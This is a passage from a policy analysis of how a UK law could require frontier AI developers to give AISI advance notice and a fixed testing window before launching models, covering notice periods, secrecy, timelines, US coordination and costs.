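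Postponements are more common, and the rules for them should be simple. GPT-5.6's public launch slipped from 26 June to 9 July, so a 30-day notice would have been due on 27 May. If the delay had restarted the 30 days on 26 June, the launch would have had to wait until 26 July, and other developers would have been discouraged from postponing. A company that postpones should only have to tell AISI promptly about the new date and any preview. A notice should still lapse eventually, because a model that launches a year late is probably not the one described in the notice.

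However, a company that gave notice on 1 September of a 1 October launch should not be able to bring the launch forward to 20 September, with only 19 days' notice, just because a rival has announced something.

If the release candidate changes during the notice period, the test for updates can determine whether the period restarts. A repair to a safeguard would not restart it, but a new version with much stronger cyber abilities would, because AISI would have been testing a significantly different model from the one due for release.

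### Keeping a launch date secret

A launch date is valuable to competitors and can also move share prices. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are publicly traded, so somebody who knew that one of them would release an unusually strong model next month, or had just withdrawn one, could make money by trading before the public found out. AISI would hold such information about several rival companies.

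Section 258A is a poor guide on secrecy because it binds the company. Respondents to the consultation had to ask when they would need permission to tell their own colleagues about a notice. An AI law should impose secrecy on officials instead and leave the developer free to talk to investors, customers and other governments. A listed company may be legally obliged to tell the market about a serious setback, and a British secrecy duty could conflict with that obligation.

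AISI would need to keep a list of everyone who has seen each notice and bar them from trading shares in AI developers and their main suppliers. The notices should be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, as merger filings are in the United States. Other parts of government should get only the information they need. The National Cyber Security Centre could urge hospitals and banks to install certain security fixes quickly, without naming the model or the launch date.

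Much of the need for secrecy ends at launch. AISI could then publish the dates on which it received the notice and got access, so that outsiders could check whether the company had complied. They cannot easily do this in the EU. Companies may resist publishing more than that. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some such redactions may protect real secrets, but it is hard to see what a company could lose by disclosing the date of a notice once its model is on sale.

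## What notice periods a UK law could fix

Parliament can borrow from eight clocks that already run in Europe, America or Britain.

| Clock | What starts it | Length | Standstill? | If the authority says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer knows its model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notice due within two weeks | No | Developer may release |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developer chooses to give access | Up to 30 days before partner release | No | Developer may release |
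| SB 53, California | Deployment | None; report due by deployment | No | Developer may release |
| UK section 258A (phone and internet companies) | Planned change to a service | "A reasonable time" before it | No | Company may make the change |
| US mergers | Complete notices | 30 days | Yes | Deal may close |
| EU mergers | Complete notice | 25 working days | Yes | Deal counts as approved |
| UK mergers, designated digital companies | Regulator accepts the report | 5 working days | Yes | Deal may close |
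| UK national security deals | Government accepts the notice | 30 working days | Yes | No approval |

None of the time limits for AI and telecoms companies delays a launch, while all four merger time limits delay the deal. National security cases are the only ones in which a company still lacks permission if the authority does not respond in time.

### British proposals and their numbers

British campaigners, peers and MPs have asked for licences, compulsory tests and powers to stop a launch. None of them seems to have said publicly how many days' notice a developer should give.

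The most detailed proposals come from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into a regulator and require a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Data centres that perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would take about 250 of the chips in the earlier training example, would also need a licence. A licence is much stricter than a notice period, because a company cannot start if the regulator does not reply.

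ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. Courts could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. A notice law could use the same daily fine. A company with a turnover of £36.5 billion a year averages £100 million a day, so launching 18 days early could cost it up to £90 million, compared with less than $1 million at the American merger rate.

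In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised compulsory vetting before release in the Commons. According to Westminster Brief, she said that AISI's analysis had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) asks for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules. These proposals concern who should have power over a model, not how early the authority should be told about it.

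### Fourteen, thirty, sixty or ninety days

The day counts available for comparison come from the American dispute over early access. To compare them, suppose that the clock starts when AISI's testers can use the release candidate, and that the developer would otherwise have had that version ready ten days before launch. Ten days is an assumption, but Apollo got even its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 only twelve days before launch. The delay is then:

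delay to launch = notice period − days the final version would have been ready anyway

| Period | Testing it allows | Delay to launch | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | A quick check that finds nothing to fix | 4 days | Some American companies; Ball and Frazier suggest two or three weeks |
| 30 days | A quick check, repairs and a retest, with ten days to spare | 20 days | The US order of June 2026, as a voluntary maximum |
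| 60 days | A full assessment that finds nothing to fix | 50 days | Apparently nobody |
| 90 days | A full assessment, repairs and a retest | 80 days | The leaked draft of the US order, also as a maximum |

A 14-day period puts little burden on developers, but it is long enough only when the tests go well. If testers find a serious fault on day 11, the developer has three days to repair it and nobody has time to check the repair. A 30-day period adds 16 days for the repair and retest. It is also about 20 working days, the figure that the EU code gives for most outside evaluations.

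The main argument for a 60-day wait is that the study with volunteers alone takes about four weeks. But volunteers can work with an earlier version of the model if AISI knows about the model early enough. Early notice could therefore provide much of the benefit of a 60-day wait without delaying the launch.

Ninety days would be long enough for nearly all testing, even if AISI ran its light, standard and elevated tests one after another, but many models stay at the frontier for less time than that. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A developer that waited 90 days could have a successor ready before it was allowed to release the original model.

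### An early notice and a fixed window

A two-stage law would require an early notice and, separately, a waiting period. The notice would be due within two weeks of the start of any training run that the developer expected to pass 10²⁵ operations. It would give a working name, a compute estimate and a contact. When staff first ran the model as an agent, the developer would add an account of how it contains the model. For a smaller model from a developer the law covers, the whole notice would be due when staff first ran it as an agent. Training and internal use could continue in the meantime.

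AISI would use the early weeks to agree security terms, recruit volunteers and write harder tests. The developer would later send its release notice with a launch date. The second stage would be a fixed window of 30 calendar days, starting when AISI's testers had a working release candidate. The developer could not launch the model to the public until the window ended.

The early notice makes a large difference to what fits into those 30 days. In the earlier estimate, a full assessment with repairs took 62 days from first access. If the volunteer study is already over, the longest remaining test takes perhaps 10 days. If set-up is done too, and the repairs are simple, the rest looks like this:

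10 days of tests + 7 of analysis + 7 of repairs + 2 of retesting = 26 days

Harder repairs, estimated at 14 days plus a week of retesting, would raise the total to 38 days. The window would then be eight days too short, although a developer with a fault that serious might well choose to postpone the launch.

Most releases shouldn't have to wait 30 days. AISI could have five working days, as the CMA has for purchases by the largest digital companies, to say whether it wants to test the model. If it didn't reply in that time, the window would end. If it did want to test, it would send the developer a list of planned tests, and the window would end once those were finished, so that AISI couldn't extend it by adding more tests.

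The clock would stop only when the developer failed to provide working access or the information AISI needed for the tests on its list. If AISI's own computers broke down, the clock would keep running.

A developer that makes an urgent repair under the exemption described earlier would have to tell AISI by the end of the next working day. If attackers are already using a flaw that an unreleased model could help to repair, the National Cyber Security Centre could allow the developer to give the affected organisations access to it at once.

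A longer period of 60 days is easier to defend for open weights, because the company cannot correct a mistake after releasing them. AISI would need the weights themselves to try to train the safeguards out of the model, as some users will. A company that wanted to sell the model sooner could launch a hosted version after 30 days and publish the weights a month later.

However, a 60-day notice period would hurt the companies that comply and do little about those that don't. R&D World reports that Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released open models within about three weeks in April 2026. If a British law had delayed Google's model by two months, users could have downloaded the Alibaba and DeepSeek models in the meantime. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that open release had so far done more good than harm and that restricting it required a high standard of evidence. A sensible compromise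 would be to end the notice period early when equally capable weights are already public, since releasing another set would add little danger.

### The Act or regulations?

A notice period set in an Act of Parliament is hard to change. The American 30-day wait for mergers has lasted since 1976 and works well enough, but five years ago nobody could have predicted how long it would take to test an AI agent. The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper recommends leaving thresholds, model access and reporting formats largely to regulations, which ministers can update without a new Act. ControlAI's draft bill also leaves much of its detail to regulations, some of which both Houses must approve under the affirmative procedure. Before setting the precautions that developers must take, ministers would have to explain their reasoning to Parliament and then review it at least every six months.

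The government's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026, shows the risk of leaving too much to ministers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated purpose is to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, and that an energy company's use of a model could be enough to make the developer a "critical supplier". Smith opposes the clause, but she reasonably complains that the government introduced it so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it.

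The Act could set maximum notice periods, say 30 days for hosted models and 60 for open weights, and provide that the wait ends if AISI says nothing. Regulations would set the actual periods within those limits, along with the compute threshold. Ministers could then shorten the wait when automated tests improved, but they would need a new bill to extend it to six months. This would give developers a firm limit, but if 30 days proved too short, passing a bill to raise it might take a year or more.

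### A launch on Monday 1 March 2027

Suppose the two-stage law were already in force and a developer planned to launch a hosted model on Monday 1 March 2027. As in the earlier EU example, the main training run takes 23 days and the developer needs another 60 days before release.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 December 2026 | Training starts |
| Tuesday 22 December | Last day for the early notice |
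| Thursday 31 December | Main training run ends |
| Monday 18 January 2027 | 30 working days before launch: developer sends the release notice |
| Friday 29 January | AISI's testers confirm that the release candidate works |
| Saturday 30 January | 30 calendar days before launch: the window starts |
| Friday 5 February | Last day for AISI to say whether it will test |
| Wednesday 10 February | A quick check that finds nothing could end the window |
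| Friday 19 February | A quick check with repairs and a retest could end it |
| Monday 1 March | Window ends; public launch |
| Wednesday 31 March | A 60-day window for open weights would end |

The law has to specify working days or calendar days. For the March launch, 30 working days' notice is due on 18 January and 30 calendar days' notice on 30 January. Calendar days are simpler for a company with offices in several countries, but they give AISI slightly less working time over Christmas. A 30-day window before a launch on Monday 4 January 2027 would contain 17 working days in England, compared with 20 for the March launch. The law should also bring forward any deadline that falls on a weekend. Otherwise a developer could switch on the connection on Saturday 30 January, when nobody at AISI would be there to report that it didn't work.

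In the example, the developer sends the release notice on 18 January, ten working days before the window starts, so that AISI has time to arrange access. This does not delay the developer, which is still finishing the model during those days.

On the same calendar, longer windows would delay this launch. Sixty days before 1 March is 31 December, when the developer has only just finished the main training run and has no release candidate. Ninety days before is 1 December, a week before training starts. A 14-day window would start on 15 February, which the developer could easily manage.

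If the connection failed on Monday 8 February and came back on Friday 12 February, the clock would stop for four days and the earliest launch would be Friday 5 March. If AISI lost four days because its own staff were busy with another model, the launch would still go ahead on 1 March.

### Running the British and American windows together

Under this design, an American review that comes first would delay the British launch. In the earlier calculation, it reduced AISI's testing time because the launch date was fixed. Here the British period doesn't start until AISI has the model. If American officials had sole access to the release candidate for 14 days from 30 January, AISI would get it on 13 February and the British launch could not happen before 15 March. With a full 30-day American review, the earliest launch date would be 31 March. If both governments started on 30 January, the launch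 would stay on 1 March.

The developer would therefore have a good reason to ask Washington to let both reviews run together. It wouldn't have that reason if a slow American review merely used up AISI's testing time. But the developer could also launch on time in America and delay the British release, and the White House might not mind. To avoid that, the law could let ministers start the British notice period on the day the American review begins, as long as AISI receives the American results and has the model for at least the last 14 days. That would be enough time for a quick check, but not to fix any problems found.

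The two governments could also share the work. *Looking ahead* (2025), a study of how AISI and the EU's AI Office might cooperate, recommends agreeing who is responsible for which evaluations, using consistent measures and meeting regularly to interpret the results. It also recommends keeping some work separate where secrecy or different priorities require it. The same approach could work with CAISI, which tested two models with AISI in 2024. If CAISI ran the cyber tests on a model and AISI ran the biology tests, neither would need to repeat the other's work, but each would have to trust the other's results.

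This depends on American permission, which a UK law can't guarantee. In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A fixed period in UK law would at least give ministers a specific request to make in talks with Washington.

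### What developers and defenders lose by waiting

A 20-day delay is 41% of the 49-day gap between a leading laboratory's releases. If a company launched every model abroad on time and in Britain 20 days later, British customers would spend about two-fifths of the year one model behind. That would put a British software company at a substantial disadvantage to its American rivals, and the disadvantage would grow as the gap between releases shrank. At the 2023 pace, the same delay would have been 12% of the gap.

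The developer can keep selling its old model during the wait, which reduces its loss. Suppose a new model would raise a company's British revenue from £4 million to £5 million a day. A 20-day wait would cost the company the extra £20 million, rather than the full £100 million the new model would earn in that time. These figures are invented, and no developer seems to have published real ones. The wait also doesn't have to slow the company's research. If every model launches 20 days late, the gap between launches stays the same, and staff can work on the next model while AISI tests this one.

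A rival covered by the same law would gain little from a company's wait, because it would have to wait too. Companies that ignore British law would gain more, especially those that publish model weights from abroad.

A notice period could also delay defenders' access to better models, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to roughly 50 organisations before any wider release, through Project Glasswing. According to R&D World, Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude had found, and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Narayan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the British government's two pilots dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. If such teams had to wait an extra 30 days for a better model, some serious flaws would stay open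 that much longer.

Project Glasswing was a limited preview, so the evidence supports early access for defenders more than an early public launch. A British law could allow such previews during the 30-day window after a release notice, for organisations approved by the National Cyber Security Centre. Defenders would then get the model at least as early as they do now, and attackers would get it later. The approved list would have to stay fairly short, because a preview for several thousand companies would effectively be a launch, and one of them would eventually give access to someone who shouldn't have it.

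Notice would also help defenders who never get access to the model. Ball and Frazier point out that developers increasingly know what their models can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against them. They imagine a model with strong hacking abilities being released days before an American election, leaving local officials no time to prepare.

### Would companies skip Britain?

The best evidence on this fear comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 7% reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the EU was 11%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 15% in Britain and 26% in the EU.

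Regulation was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, mostly data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk that regulatory barriers will delay their citizens' access to the latest models. Smith uses the 7% figure to argue that regulation is already delaying access in Britain.

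That is less true of 2026 than of the eight years as a whole. In the first five months of the year, GovAI found no publicly released model that reached Britain or the EU late, although companies gave some models only to selected users. Over the eight years, the highest-ranked model never reached Britain late. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to access than European regulation.

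Still, these figures are only a rough guide to what a 30-day standstill would do. Data protection law creates doubt about whether a product is legal, which can keep a company away for months, whereas a standstill creates a delay of known length. The EU AI Act is a closer comparison, and GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed any release. But the EU could not fine these developers until August 2026, after the study ended, and the Act doesn't make them wait before launch. The evidence therefore supports a British duty to give notice fairly well, but it is a much weaker guide to the effects of a British standstill.

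A standstill would most likely delay some models briefly in Britain. In GovAI's clearest example of a delay to a leading model, the Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days late, while the version for software developers arrived on the same day as in America. Companies can evidently treat one market, or even one product, differently when they have a reason to. Parliament could start by requiring only notice and access, watch whether launches were delayed, and add the standstill later through regulations approved by both Houses. The drawback is that, until then, a developer could give notice and still launch before the tests were finished.

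### Can AISI keep up?

A testing window is of little use if nobody is free to test, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. As estimated earlier, forty releases a year with 30 days of testing each would mean about 3.3 models under test on an average day.

The exits from the window reduce that number. Suppose AISI declines to test 16 of the forty and lets them go after a week, gives another 16 a quick check with repairs and a retest, and keeps 8 for the full 30 days:

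(16 × 7 + 16 × 20 + 8 × 30) ÷ 365 ≈ 1.8 models at once

If half of AISI's 100 specialists worked on these tests, there would be an average of about 27 people for each model, but several launches in the same week would still cause problems. This figure also leaves out the volunteer studies on earlier versions, which would take up staff before the window began. Developers could help pay for more testers. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring this, because other regulated industries already contribute to the cost of testing and monitoring.

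### Notice without a power to stop a release

Even if AISI uses the whole notice period and finds a serious danger, the developer may still launch the model. A peer told the Lords in June 2026 that this had already happened. According to the exchange published by Westminster Brief, the peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.

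Ministers have no general power of that kind. In January, a parliamentary question asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might seriously help users to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Narayan replied that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use, and he referred to laws for particular sectors. Those laws may help once a hospital or a bank is using the model, but they are poorly suited to a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

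Notice has some force even without a veto. The developer would launch knowing that AISI had warned it in writing, and a court or parliamentary committee might later ask to see the warning. This pressure would probably work best on large companies with reputations and shareholders to protect, and less well on a company about to fall behind its competitors. Defenders could also use the notice period to prepare for the specific danger that the testers had found.

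Parliament could allow a longer delay without giving AISI a permanent veto. If the tests found a severe danger that the developer had not repaired, a minister could extend the standstill once, by up to 30 days, with written reasons and a right to a quick appeal. The Act would have to make this an exception to its 30-day limit. The harder repairs overran the window by eight days, so a full extension would cover them with three weeks to spare. Leaving the decision to a minister would also follow the Tony Blair Institute's advice that AISI should not become a regulator, because companies might be less open with it if it could punish them.

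After the extension, a developer could launch unless Parliament had also created the emergency powers that the peers want.
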